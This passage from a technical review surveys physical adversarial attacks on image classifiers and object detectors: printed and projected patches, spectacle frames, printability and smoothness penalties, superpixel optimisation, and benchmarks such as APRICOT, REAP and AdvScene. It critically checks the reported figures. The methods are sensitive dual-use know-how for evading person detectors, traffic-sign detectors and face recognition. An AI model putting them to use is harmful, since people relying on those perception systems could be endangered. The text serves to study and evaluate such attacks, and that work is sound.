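The T-shirt succeeded against YOLOv2, a version of the detector from the stop-sign tests, 74 per cent of the time digitally and 57 per cent physically. An earlier adversarial patch succeeded 18 per cent of the time when printed on a T-shirt. The gap suggests that modelling cloth helps, but the two patterns came from different attacks, so the spline may not account for the whole difference.

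### Work from 2025 and 2026

Designers of recent attacks still have to choose which conditions to sample. The projector loop that Biton and colleagues built in 2025 needs no model of light or sensor noise, but it does not expose its patterns to the range of viewpoints that EOT samples. Shrestha and colleagues simulated viewpoint, print and light for their 2026 roof decals, but only for a camera looking almost straight down.

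## How are printing and the camera built into the optimisation?

EOT optimises a perturbation to withstand changes of viewpoint and light, but the printer and then the camera also alter the pattern. An attacker can penalise patterns that are likely to print or photograph badly, simulate printing and photography, or run the optimisation through real devices.

### How a print differs from its file

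Printers can't reproduce the most vivid colours because ink and paper only reflect the light that falls on them. Many other colours come out slightly wrong, and the errors vary with the ink and paper. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) designed printed spectacle frames to fool face recognition. When they printed and scanned perturbations, the average error per pixel was 22.9, with a standard deviation of 38.2, so some pixels were far off.

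Fine detail also disappears with distance. If a camera moves back from a checkerboard whose cells alternate between brightness 0.2 and 0.8 until each pixel covers a two-by-two block of cells, every pixel records 0.5 and the checkerboard becomes plain grey. The pattern would still be visible if the cells were twice as wide and lined up with the pixels. Shrinking the picture in software causes the same blending, and sensor noise hides the pattern more easily once blending has lowered the contrast.

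In the end-to-end study by Biton and colleagues, digital patches cut average detector confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, while printed ones cut it only to 0.90, less than a quarter of the digital reduction. Printed patches were weaker on both detectors. On YOLOv3, average confidence was 0.96 without a patch, 0.55 with a digital one and 0.88 with a printed one. On Faster R-CNN, the figures were 0.98, 0.77 and 0.93. The printed patch worked best on a cup, where it lowered YOLOv3's confidence from 0.97 to 0.58. On a potted plant, confidence rose from 0.81 without the patch to 0.87 with it.

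Biton and colleagues found that, on average, 99.34 per cent of the pixels differed between their digital patches and camera images of the printed ones. They attribute this to inconsistent printing, but the percentage is weak evidence for that, since most pixels also differed between their repeat photographs of an unchanged scene. The size of the differences is more informative, as the largest change at any one pixel averaged 221 levels out of 255 between the digital patches and the camera images, compared with 75 between repeat photographs.

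In a further comparison, the printed patches changed the picture by only about a third as much as the digital ones, measured by ℓ2 length. This suggests that printing made them much fainter. The exact ratio is somewhat uncertain, because adding a printed patch changed the picture less (6,606) than repeat photographs differed from each other in the other experiment (8,264).

### Penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt edges

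Sharif and colleagues introduced two penalties that many later attacks adopted. Wang and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on physical attacks and listed these penalties and EOT as the three widely used ways to make such attacks more robust.

The non-printability score (NPS), which also appears in RP2, depends on a set $P$ of printable colours, each written as three numbers between 0 and 1. The score of a pixel $\hat p$ is the product of its distances to all of them,

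$$\mathrm{NPS}(\hat p)=\prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|,$$

and the score of a perturbation is the sum over its pixels. If a pixel matches any printable colour exactly, one of the distances is zero and so is the product.

Total variation (TV) penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras record poorly and which look unnatural:

$$\mathrm{TV}(r)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2+(r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}.$$

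For a worked example, take an invented printer that can produce only two shades of grey, 0.2 and 0.8, and a patch of two by two pixels:

$$r=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&1.0\\0.5&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two pixels at 0.2 are printable and score zero. The white pixel is 0.8 from one shade and 0.2 from the other, so it scores $0.8\times0.2=0.16$. The pixel at 0.5 scores $0.3\times0.3=0.09$. The patch's NPS is the sum of these scores, 0.25.

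TV compares each pixel with the one below it and the one to its right, and counts a missing neighbour as no difference. The top left pixel contributes $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.8^2}=0.85$, the top right 0.8, the bottom left 0.3 and the bottom right 0, so TV is about 1.95.

| Patch (top row / bottom row) | NPS | TV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 1.0 / 0.5, 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.95 |
| Checkerboard: 0.2, 0.8 / 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 2.05 |
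| Stripes: 0.2, 0.8 / 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | 1.20 |

The non-printability score (NPS) is the same for the checkerboard and the stripes because it does not depend on where the colours are. Total variation (TV) is lower for the stripes because they have fewer edges.

In the example, white gets a higher penalty than the pixel at 0.5, although it is closer to a printable shade (0.2 against 0.3), because the NPS formula multiplies the distances to both shades. The penalty also depends heavily on the size of the palette. If a pixel is 0.5 away from each of 30 printable colours, its score is $0.5^{30}$, about one billionth, although no colour on the palette is a close match.

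Sharif and colleagues printed a chart that sampled a fifth of all possible colours, photographed it, and reduced the more than 10,000 distinct results to 30 representative colours to save computation. They also used the chart to make a colour map $m$, which gives the colour that the printer produces for each colour requested. To print a colour $p$, they requested the colour $\tilde p$ that made $|p-m(\tilde p)|$ as small as possible. For example, if the printer turns 0.7 into 0.6, an attacker who wants 0.6 requests 0.7. The map corrects colours that the printer can produce but gets wrong, while NPS steers the search away from colours it can't produce.

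The full objective for impersonating a person $c_t$ adds both penalties to the classification loss over a set $X$ of photographs of the attacker:

$$\min_r\;\sum_{x\in X}J(x+r,\,c_t)+\kappa_1\,\mathrm{TV}(r)+\kappa_2\,\mathrm{NPS}(r).$$

The weights κ₁ and κ₂ set how much attack strength is traded for smoothness and printable colours. The search also applied small random shifts and rotations to the frames to account for how real glasses move on a face.

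Three of the researchers wore the printed frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. When they tried only to avoid recognition, they succeeded against two networks in 80 to 100 per cent of images. Impersonating a particular person was less consistent. Four of the six attempts succeeded in at least 87 per cent of images, and the other two in about 16 per cent. One wearer needed larger frames against one of the networks. All the printed frames used both penalties, so these results can't show how much each penalty contributed.

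### Do the penalties help?

In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) later trained many patches to attack person detectors, some with TV and some without, and found a negligible difference in digital tests. This suggests that smoothness does little to weaken an attack, but the tests involved no camera, so they don't show how much TV helps in print.

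Bagley and colleagues compared an earlier patch, AdvPatch, with one trained by the same method but without NPS. They measured the average precision of the YOLOv2 detector, which summarises how completely and accurately it finds people, so a lower score means a stronger attack. YOLOv2 scored 24.97 with AdvPatch and 44.60 with the patch trained without NPS. This is surprising because NPS penalises unprintable colours, which restricts the attacker's choices and should, if anything, weaken a digital attack.

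NPS may have led the search to a simpler pattern that worked better on new pictures. But the comparison used only one patch of each kind, and two training runs can produce different patches for reasons unrelated to NPS.

Bagley and colleagues nevertheless left NPS out of their method. They displayed their patches on a screen, where earlier work by Hoory and colleagues had found the term unnecessary. This is reasonable because a screen doesn't have to convert colours into ink, although Sharif and colleagues point out that screens also have a limited colour range. Success on a screen doesn't show that an attacker can drop NPS when printing. Testing that would require printing several patches trained with NPS and several without it, keeping everything else the same.

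### Superpixels: patterns that survive rescaling

TV penalises sharp edges everywhere, including useful ones between large areas of colour. To keep those edges and remove only the fine detail that blending would destroy, Bagley and colleagues divided the patch into superpixels, which are irregular regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and gave each region a single colour.

An algorithm called SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) forms the regions. It measures how far a pixel $x_i$ is from the centre $\mu_j$ of region $j$ by combining the distance in position, $D_s$, with the distance in colour, $D_c$:

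$$D(x_i,\mu_j)=\sqrt{\omega D_s^2+D_c^2}.$$

SLIC assigns pixels to nearby centres, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats. Each pixel then takes the average colour of its region. A larger ω makes the regions more compact, but they follow the colours less closely.

Earlier attacks ran SLIC once, before the optimisation, and kept the regions fixed. Bagley and colleagues run it at every step so that the regions can change along with the pattern. A pixel either belongs to a region or doesn't, so the assignment has no useful gradient. They therefore hold the assignments fixed during each backward pass, assuming that a very small change of colour won't move a pixel into another region.

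They derive the remaining gradient from the implicit function theorem, which gives the slope of a solution without differentiating every step of the algorithm that found it. The result is simple. Let $C$ be one colour channel of the original patch and $\hat C$ the same channel after grouping. Let $A$ be a table with a 1 where a pixel belongs to a region and 0 elsewhere, and let Γ contain one divided by the number of pixels in each region. Then

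$$\frac{\partial\hat C}{\partial C}=A\,\Gamma A^\top.$$

In the backward pass, this replaces each pixel's gradient with the average gradient of its region. If a region has three pixels with gradients of 6, −3 and 3, all three receive a gradient of 2 and move together. If the gradients were 6, −3 and −3, they would cancel and the region would keep its colour. The search therefore can't produce patterns that need neighbouring pixels in the same region to move in opposite directions. When SLIC runs again at the next step, pixels whose colours have drifted can join another region, which moves the boundaries.

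The digital tests used photographs of people and gave the attack white-box access to the YOLOv2 detector. The detector's own output on the unaltered photographs served as the correct answer, so the score without a patch is 100.

| Patch | Average precision of YOLOv2 |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random pixels | 92.23 |
| AdvPatch without NPS | 44.60 |
| Patch grouped only after training | 30.64 |
| AdvPatch | 24.97 |
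| Superpixel patch, 4,000 regions | 22.23 |
| Superpixel patch, 3,600 regions | 16.28 |

Grouping the pixels after training gave a weaker attack than AdvPatch, so the benefit depended on including the regions in the search. The size of that benefit is uncertain. The two superpixel patches scored 6 points apart, although their settings differed only by 10 per cent in the number of regions. That difference is twice the gap between AdvPatch and the weaker superpixel patch. Bagley and colleagues trained patches with between 500 and 4,000 regions, and if they picked these two for their good results, some of the lead over AdvPatch could be luck. Across that range, patches with fewer than 1,000 regions were ineffective, and adding regions beyond about 1,000 brought no further improvement. In physical tests, the superpixel patches also beat AdvPatch at most of the distances tried.

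### Learning to imitate a printer and camera

Penalties describe a good pattern only in general terms. Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, instead trained a network to predict what a particular printer and phone camera would do to a picture. They printed and photographed 200 images, which gave them pairs of files and photographs. One network, $p$, turned a file $x$ into an imitation photograph, while a second network, $C$, estimated the probability that a picture was a real photograph. The second network was trained to raise the following quantity and the first to lower it:

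$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log C(x^V)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-C(p(x))\big)\big],$$

where $x^V$ is a real photograph. Jan and colleagues tried two versions of the first network. Pix2pix also had to match each real photograph pixel by pixel, while cycleGAN had to produce pictures from which another network could recover the original file.

Jan and colleagues ran the clean image through this network once, took the resulting imitation photograph as the new starting image, and used EOT to add a perturbation to it. This is simpler than passing each perturbed image through the network and sending the gradient back through it. They reasoned that an image that has already lost its fragile detail will lose less when someone prints and photographs it.

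They checked this by printing and photographing 30 images up to four times in a row. A standard measure of similarity to the original, which is 1 for identical pictures, fell to 0.69, 0.54, 0.49 and 0.42, so the first round changed the images most. The mean squared error was weaker evidence, because it rose by about 1,800 in the first round and 1,400 in each of the next two, and levelled off only in the fourth.

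The main test used 102 new images. Each attack had to make the classifier output the label it had given the lowest probability for the original image, which is about the hardest target. All the attacks succeeded every time on the digital image files.

| Attack | Photographed prints given the target label |
|---|---|
| Iterative gradient attack, no allowance for printing | 0% |
| RP2 | 55% |
| EOT | 78% |
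| EOT on a real photograph of the print | 84% |
| EOT on a cycleGAN imitation | 85% |
| EOT on a pix2pix imitation | 91% |

The learned model helped, but accurate imitation doesn't seem to be the reason. CycleGAN's pictures were closer to real photographs than pix2pix's, but its attacks did slightly worse. Using a real photograph instead did no better than either model. Jan and colleagues suggest that pix2pix removes more of the original image's features, which makes the picture easier to attack.

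The comparison with plain EOT is also uneven. All these attacks used a budget of 30 levels, but the new method's budget started from the imitation photograph, which already differed from the original file. One round of real printing and photographing gave a mean squared error of 1,789, or a typical difference of about 42 levels if the error is an average over colour values from 0 to 255. The final picture could therefore differ from the original by much more than 30 levels.

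Equipment mattered about as much as the method. When Jan and colleagues switched to a higher-resolution laser printer, plain EOT's score rose from 78 to 91 per cent, matching the pix2pix version's score on the first printer. The pix2pix version rose to 97 per cent, even though its network had learned to imitate the first printer. Changing the phone lowered plain EOT's score from 78 to 68 per cent, but lowered the pix2pix version's only from 91 to 90.

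### Real devices in the loop

An attacker who owns the printer and camera doesn't need to model them. The obstacle is that nobody can differentiate a sheet of paper. Xu and colleagues, whose faint printed perturbations came up earlier, solved this with a straight-through gradient estimate, which is the same idea as BPDA. If $d$ stands for printing, photographing and cropping, they computed

$$f\big(x+\delta+\operatorname{sg}[\,d(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\,]\big),$$

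where sg, for "stop gradient", tells the software to treat what is inside the brackets as a constant. The two copies of $x+\delta$ cancel in the forward pass, so the model $f$ receives the real photograph, and the backward pass skips the printer and camera.

Xu and colleagues argue that the straight-through estimate always gets the gradient's sign right, because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph, and that FGSM and PGD use only the sign. But blur can make the sign wrong. Suppose half of a printed pixel's brightness reaches the matching pixel in the photograph and a quarter reaches each of two neighbours. If the loss has a slope of 1 at the matching pixel and −2 at each neighbour, the true slope is $0.5-0.5-0.5=-0.5$, but the straight-through estimate is 1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that poor cropping causes similar errors.

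The estimate still helped, both in the PGD test at 4 levels described earlier and in other tests. The table shows how many of the six photographed prints the classifier labelled correctly. Without perturbations, it labelled five correctly.

| Attack and budget (levels out of 255) | Computed on files | Computed through the devices |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 4 | 3 | 2 |
| FGSM, 16 | 2 | 0 |
| PGD, 2 | 3 | 2 |
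| PGD, 4 | 3 | 0 |
| PGD, 16 | 2 | 0 |

Including the printer and camera in the optimisation at a budget of 4 levels helped more than raising PGD's budget from 4 to 16 levels without them. Every step required a new print and photograph, and the whole experiment took 113 of them.

For patches, Xu and colleagues replaced the printer and camera with CARLA, a driving simulator whose graphics engine can't supply gradients. They used CARLA's full image, including lighting, weather and obstructions, for the forward pass, and a simple renderer that only placed the flat patch in the right perspective for the backward pass. In 20 street scenes, perturbing a painting by at most 8 levels lowered a detector's average precision from 43.29 to 4.22 per cent. The detector missed 436 objects instead of 306, and also reported many that weren't there. Without CARLA in the optimisation, even a patch with no limit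 on its colours lowered average precision only to 38.73 per cent. These simulated results show that the attack can work with a complex renderer, but not that such a faint patch would still work after printing.

The projector loop of Biton and colleagues is faster, since no step needs a new print. They tested it on small objects in a laboratory, including a car 33 centimetres long. YOLOv3's confidence, measured through one camera lens, was as follows:

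| Object | Printed patch | Projected patch |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0 |
| Car | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 |

When Biton and colleagues took the higher of the scores from two lenses, the projected patches left confidence between 0.13 and 0.59, so the success was partly specific to one view. The projector also spilled light around the patch and changed the picture about four times as much as the printed patches did, measured by ℓ2 length. Because the comparison was with printed patches, some of the improvement may have come from stronger light rather than from the loop. The effect also varied with the surface, as a projected patch removed all of another detector's confidence in white, light grey and yellow cups but less than half of its confidence in orange and blue ones.

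### Why most physical perturbations are visible

Sharif and colleagues first tried invisible changes to the face. In digital images, changing the face's pixels by an average of only 1.7 fooled a face recognition network every time. But the error from printing and scanning was more than 13 times as large, and nobody could colour a real face that precisely. They therefore moved the perturbation to spectacle frames, which covered about 6.5 per cent of the picture and could be any colour.

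Whether a perturbation survives printing depends on the kind of printing error as well as its size. If a printer makes every colour 20 levels darker, a 4-level perturbation survives, because the perturbed and unperturbed prints still differ by 4 levels. Errors do more harm when they blur neighbouring pixels together or vary unpredictably. This distinction helps to explain how the 4-level perturbations of Xu and colleagues could survive an office laser printer.

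But those perturbations were tested under unusually favourable conditions. They covered the whole image, the photographer held the phone in roughly the same place each time, and they had been optimised using the same printer and camera. An attacker who doesn't know which camera will take the picture, or from where, needs a pattern that still works after errors that weren't included in the optimisation. Like handling a wider range of viewpoints, this usually requires larger perturbed areas and stronger contrasts, which people can see.

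Visibility is a disadvantage for the attacker because, as Xu and colleagues note, it has led to defences that scan for strange textures. Many attackers settle for a pattern that looks innocent. Spectacle frames are a good disguise because people wear them anyway, but Sharif and colleagues concede that only tests with human observers could measure how inconspicuous their frames were.

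## How is survival in the physical world tested?

Sharif and colleagues photographed their spectacle frames in one room at one distance, and Xu and colleagues held the phone in roughly the same place for all six prints. Tests like these show that a perturbation can survive in the physical world, but not how often it would from other distances or in other light. Real photographs include every physical effect, whether or not anyone understands it, but taking them is slow and nobody can repeat the conditions exactly. Tests on a computer are fast and repeatable, but include only the effects that someone has modelled. Researchers have tried several compromises:

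| Test | What the tester controls | What is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Printing and photographing | Image, printer and camera | Most viewpoints and scenes, because every photograph takes work |
| Fixed collection of photographs | Only the model or defence | New perturbations |
| Digital insertion into real photographs | Perturbation, and its size and place on the object | Printing errors, other views of the same object |
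| Simulator | Camera, objects, weather and traffic | Real surfaces and real places |
| Reconstructed real scene | Perturbation and camera position | Printing errors, changes of light |

### Printing and photographing

Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and perturbed versions of each image side by side, with QR codes in the corners of the sheet so that software could find and crop the pictures. They took the photographs by hand in ordinary indoor light, pointing the phone roughly straight at the page. To measure how many perturbations this undid, they defined the destruction rate:

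$$d=\frac{\sum_k C(X_k)\,\big[1-C(X_k^{\mathrm{adv}})\big]\,C\big(T(X_k^{\mathrm{adv}})\big)}{\sum_k C(X_k)\,\big[1-C(X_k^{\mathrm{adv}})\big]}.$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the classifier labels an image correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $T$ stands for printing, photographing and cropping. The denominator is the number of images that the classifier gets right without the perturbation and wrong with it. The numerator is the number of those that it gets right again after $T$. If an attack works on 50 image files and the classifier labels 20 of the photographs correctly, the destruction rate is 40 per cent. Lu and colleagues used the same measure for changes in camera distance.

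Kurakin and colleagues tested each attack on randomly chosen images, and again on images that the classifier had confidently misclassified in digital form after the attack. An attacker who can choose the image would seem to do better with the second kind.

| Attack, with a budget of 16 levels | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.5% | 5.1% |
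| Iterative | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely class | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Choosing images that were misclassified with high confidence made FGSM attacks more likely to survive printing and photographing, but made both iterative attacks less likely to survive. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks often reach high confidence through subtle changes that printing and photographing destroy.

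The destruction rate doesn't correct for errors that printing and photographing cause by themselves. When the attack on the least likely class was limited to changes of 2 levels, its destruction rate on the chosen images was 93.1 per cent, which counts 6.9 per cent of its perturbations as surviving. The classifier also got 7.8 per cent of the clean prints wrong, although it had labelled all the clean files correctly, so the perturbation had no measurable effect on the prints. For FGSM at 16 levels, by contrast, the classifier misread 94.9 per cent of the perturbed prints and 18.2 per cent of the clean ones.

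### A fixed collection of photographs

Laboratories can't compare results if they photograph different patches in different rooms, so Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) published *APRICOT*, a shared collection of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. They designed each patch with EOT to make a detector report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers photographed the patches with their phones in public places, indoors and outdoors, and chose the distances and angles themselves.

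Since the scenes also contained real objects, Braunegg and colleagues needed a rule for which detections to blame on the patch. They counted a detection if its confidence was above 0.3 and the area it shared with the patch's box was at least a tenth of the area that the two boxes covered together. They ignored boxes more than twice the size of the patch, which might belong to something real, such as a bench on which the patch was lying. Against the detectors used to compute them, the patches had the following success rates:

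| Detector | Intended object, digital | Intended object, photographed | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The patches were much smaller in the photographs, so printing and photographing may not explain the whole drop. They generally filled about 2 per cent of the picture, compared with 5 to 25 per cent in the digital test. Among Faster R-CNN patches that filled less than a tenth of the picture, targeted success was 7 per cent digitally and 15 per cent in the photographs, so size can account for the whole drop in that detector's targeted score. In the same group, success with any object still fell from 80 to 41 per cent, though the photographed patches were usually smaller here too.

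The scores for any object are also hard to interpret because the collection has no photographs of a brightly coloured square without an attack for comparison. A detector might mistake such a square for a kite too, since detectors in the digital test often mistook square patches for kites and round ones for doughnuts.

Annotators judged only 15 photographs in the collection to show a patch at an angle above 45 degrees. They estimated the angles by eye because nobody measured them when taking the photographs. Braunegg and colleagues report that patches seen at steep angles triggered a detection of any kind at the highest rate, but for Faster R-CNN this finding is based on 7 successes in 9 photographs.

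### Inserting a patch into real photographs

A researcher with a new patch can't test it on old photographs of other patches. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, made it possible to insert any patch digitally into real street scenes. They labelled 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 photographs and worked out two transformations for each sign. One tilts and scales the patch to match the sign, usually from four points on the sign's outline. The other adjusts the colours of the patch $P$ to the light on the sign:

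$$P_{\text{relit}}=\alpha P+\beta.$$

β is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and α is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. On a sign in shade, the 20th percentile might be 0.1 and the 80th 0.5, so β would be 0.1 and α 0.4. A white cell of the patch (1.0) would then appear as 0.5 and a black cell (0) as 0.1. An attacker can backpropagate through both transformations.

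To check how realistic their rendered patches were, Hingun and colleagues took 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without a patch. They rendered the patch onto each photograph that lacked one and compared the result with the photograph of the real patch. The root-mean-square colour error was 0.11, or about 28 levels out of 255. That may be acceptable for a patch with bold contrasts, but it is about seven times the size of a faint perturbation of 4 levels.

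Attacks that succeed nearly every time on simpler benchmarks failed on most REAP images. Results on simplified, synthetic versions of REAP correlated poorly with results on the full benchmark. Lighting and the patch's position affected success most, and perspective somewhat less.

Lighting matters in REAP because leaving out the relighting step can make a patch much brighter than the sign under it, an advantage that no printed patch would have. Kurakin and colleagues found that changes of brightness undid few perturbations, but they changed the brightness of the whole picture rather than of the perturbation alone.

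REAP uses one α and one β for each sign, so it can't reproduce a shadow across half the sign. It also doesn't model the printer. Each photograph shows a sign from one position, so a tester can't follow the same patch as the camera approaches.

Simulators such as CARLA do allow this, and they also let the tester place objects anywhere. Hingun and colleagues object that building varied scenes takes a lot of work and that the simulated images are much less realistic than photographs.

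### Screens and cardboard people

Bagley and colleagues, whose superpixel patches were described earlier, instead ran their tests in a real laboratory with controlled lighting. They put a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, so that the pose stayed fixed and every patch appeared in exactly the same place. They varied the distance from 2 to 9 metres, the horizontal angle from −45 to 45 degrees, and the vertical angle from −20 to 20 degrees. They took the detector's highest score in each video frame and averaged these scores over the frames. As controls, they repeated the test with a black screen and with random noise.

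As the camera moved back, the detector generally became less confident about the cut-outs even when the screen was black or showed noise. Without these controls, a tester would have attributed to the patches a loss of confidence that came from distance alone.

The effect of the trained patches also tended to shrink with distance, but in a number of cases it jumped sharply at particular distances. Bagley and colleagues had expected the patches to work best from straight ahead and steadily worse towards the sides, but the results matched this only roughly. They suggest losses in the imaging process and ambient light as causes, though ambient light would be surprising because they controlled it in the room. The jumps may also occur because a small change in distance alters how the patch's fine detail lines up with the camera's pixels. Repeating the measurements on another day would help show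 whether the jumps are real or due to chance. If they are real, the result of a test at two or three distances could depend heavily on which distances were chosen.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 30 patches at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five light levels and from angles of up to 90 degrees on either side. Attacks weakened with distance and in brighter light. The detector's average precision in finding people rose from 60 to 85 per cent with distance, although they report this rise as starting at 0 metres, which isn't one of their listed distances. The defences did worst within 30 degrees of straight ahead, where average precision was 30 to 50 per cent lower than at other angles.

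These trends are plausible but rest on little data. The study used 540 frames, or 18 per patch. Five light levels and three distances make 15 combinations, so each patch has little more than one frame per combination, even before accounting for angle. The effect of light is hard to interpret without matching pictures of people who carry no patch, because better light could help the detector see everyone. The lack of these pictures may hide part of the effect of distance too. If people without patches also became harder to detect further away, as the cut-outs did, the patches lost more of their effect than the rise of 25 points suggests.

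### Reconstructing a real scene

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, wanted to test a patch in a real place but choose the camera position freely. Their method has four steps:

1. Photograph the scene without a patch from many positions and reconstruct it by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs.
2. Choose one view, called the anchor view, and compute a patch for it with an existing attack.
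3. Embed the patch in the reconstruction.
4. Move a virtual camera through the scene and run the model on the picture from each position.

The third step is difficult because the attack exists in only one view. Many arrangements of blobs look right in that view but wrong from the side; for example, the patch might float in front of a sign. Yuan and Zhang therefore recolour the blobs that already form the object's surface and add new ones for the patch's fine detail. They fit a plane to the visible surface and keep the new blobs close to it. The optimisation also penalises any change to the rest of the scene.

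Leaving out the optimisation of the new blobs raised the colour error inside the patch from 0.127 to 0.333. Letting the new blobs drift off the surface lowered this error to 0.115, but raised the depth error in other views from 0.124 to 0.135. The reconstruction then matched the anchor view better but was less accurate in the other views, which the test is meant to evaluate.

The aim is to measure the patch's operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which it succeeds:

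$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta \mid S(\theta)=1\}.$$

Each condition θ consists of nine numbers. Three describe where the camera points, three its position relative to the object, and three its zoom and framing. $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds under that condition and 0 if it fails.

A detector may miss a distant or slanted sign even without a patch, so Yuan and Zhang also calculate the attack gain for each group of conditions $\mathcal{B}$:

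$$\mathrm{AG}(\mathcal{B})=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{patch}}(\mathcal{B})-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}(\mathcal{B}).$$

If a detector misses a sign in 50 of 100 views with a patch and in 30 of the same views without one, the attack success rate is 50 per cent but the attack gain is 20 percentage points. Some of that gain may come just from covering part of the sign. To measure that effect separately, a tester needs a random patch of the same size, like the unoptimised decals that Shrestha and colleagues used.

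Yuan and Zhang applied the method to 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. They produced 2,457 views of each scene by varying one of the nine numbers at a time, using 91 values for each number and three slightly different versions of each value. These views cover only slices of the envelope, so they wouldn't show that a patch might tolerate a longer distance or a steeper angle but not both together.

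### Does the reconstruction predict what a printed patch does?

Yuan and Zhang printed patches for seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They photographed each object with its patch from many positions, estimated the camera's position for each photo, and rendered the reconstructed scene from the same position. For comparison, they also used the usual shortcut of pasting a flat patch onto a rendering of the clean scene and adjusting its shape to the view. All the attacks were targeted, and all were against the same image classifier.

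| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Reconstruction | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
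| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

In close, oblique views, the flat overlay predicted success in 59.85 per cent of cases, but the printed patch succeeded in only 0.19 per cent. Yuan and Zhang explain that an overlay can keep the patch looking as if it faces the camera, while a real patch on a slanted surface does not. The reconstruction's predictions for these views were almost exactly right.

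Yuan and Zhang measure agreement as one minus the absolute difference between the two success rates. Over all views, this gives $1-|0.4596-0.4526|=99.30$ per cent for the reconstruction and 93.54 per cent for the overlay. The first figure greatly overstates the reconstruction's accuracy because overestimates in some rows cancel underestimates in others. Beyond 3 metres, the reconstruction overestimated success by 17 percentage points from nearly straight ahead and by 15 points at moderate angles. If each of the eight rows counts equally, it was wrong by 6.3 points on average, compared with the 0.7-point difference between the overall rates. The overlay was wrong by 19 points on average, so the reconstruction was still much the better predictor in general, but the overlay was more accurate in both long-range rows.

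The two tests can also agree on average while disagreeing about individual photographs. If a printed patch succeeded only in the first 50 of 100 views and the rendered one only in the last 50, the formula would give 100 per cent agreement, even though the two tests disagreed on every view.

Oddly, in the printed results, patches viewed at angles beyond 45 degrees almost never worked from less than a metre away but worked in two-thirds of views from 1 to 3 metres. Distance may not be the reason, because the test used only seven objects, each with its own patch. The two distance ranges may contain different mixtures of objects, and one strong patch could dominate the result for either range.

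Yuan and Zhang acknowledge the long-range errors and restrict their main conclusions to near and medium distances. The driving-scene results are therefore less well supported, because a camera on a car generally sees roadside signs from more than 3 metres away. The driving tests also used detectors, while the comparison with printed patches used only a classifier.

### What widens the envelope?

In the reconstructed scenes with everyday objects, targeted attacks succeeded most often near the anchor view and much less often as the camera moved away. Rolling the camera about its viewing axis made little difference, because the patch keeps its size and shape in the image. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed outside a certain range of distances and angles. In the driving scenes, the envelopes were lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side.

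Yuan and Zhang then changed one ingredient of the attack at a time to see which ones widened the envelope. They plotted the success rates as curves without listing them, but they give the settings exactly. For EOT, the main ones were:

| EOT | Samples per step | Largest rotation | Range of sizes | Range of brightness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anchor view only | None | None | None | Almost no success across the scene |
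| Weak | 4 | 5° | 0.95–1.05 | 0.95–1.05 | Slight improvement |
| Strong | 8 | 20° | 0.7–1.25 | 0.75–1.25 | Much wider envelope |
| Very strong | 16 | 30° | 0.6–1.4 | 0.65–1.35 | No consistent gain over strong |

The number of samples rose together with the ranges, so the comparison can't separate their effects. In a second comparison, patches trained only with geometric changes, such as rotation, perspective and size, did about as well as full EOT across viewing angles, but full EOT stayed effective over a wider range of distances. Patches trained only with blur, noise and compression, or only with reduced camera resolution, had success rates close to zero in most conditions.

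The other components mattered much less. Yuan and Zhang tried weights of 0, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 for the non-printability score (NPS) and got nearly the same curves. For total variation (TV), they tried 0, 0.5, 2.5 and 5.0. Higher weights tended to help a little around the best distances, but the envelope kept its shape. Penalizing the ℓ2 size of the patch also had little effect.

The result for EOT is believable because the reconstruction reproduces viewpoint better than anything else. The result for NPS is less informative than it seems, because the method embeds the digital patch in the scene without printing it. Colours that no printer can reproduce therefore appear exactly as the attacker intended, and a penalty on such colours can't show its benefit. The experiment suggests that NPS has little downside for the attacker, but whether it helps in print remains as uncertain as it was after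 the screen tests of Bagley and colleagues.

### What a sound test reports

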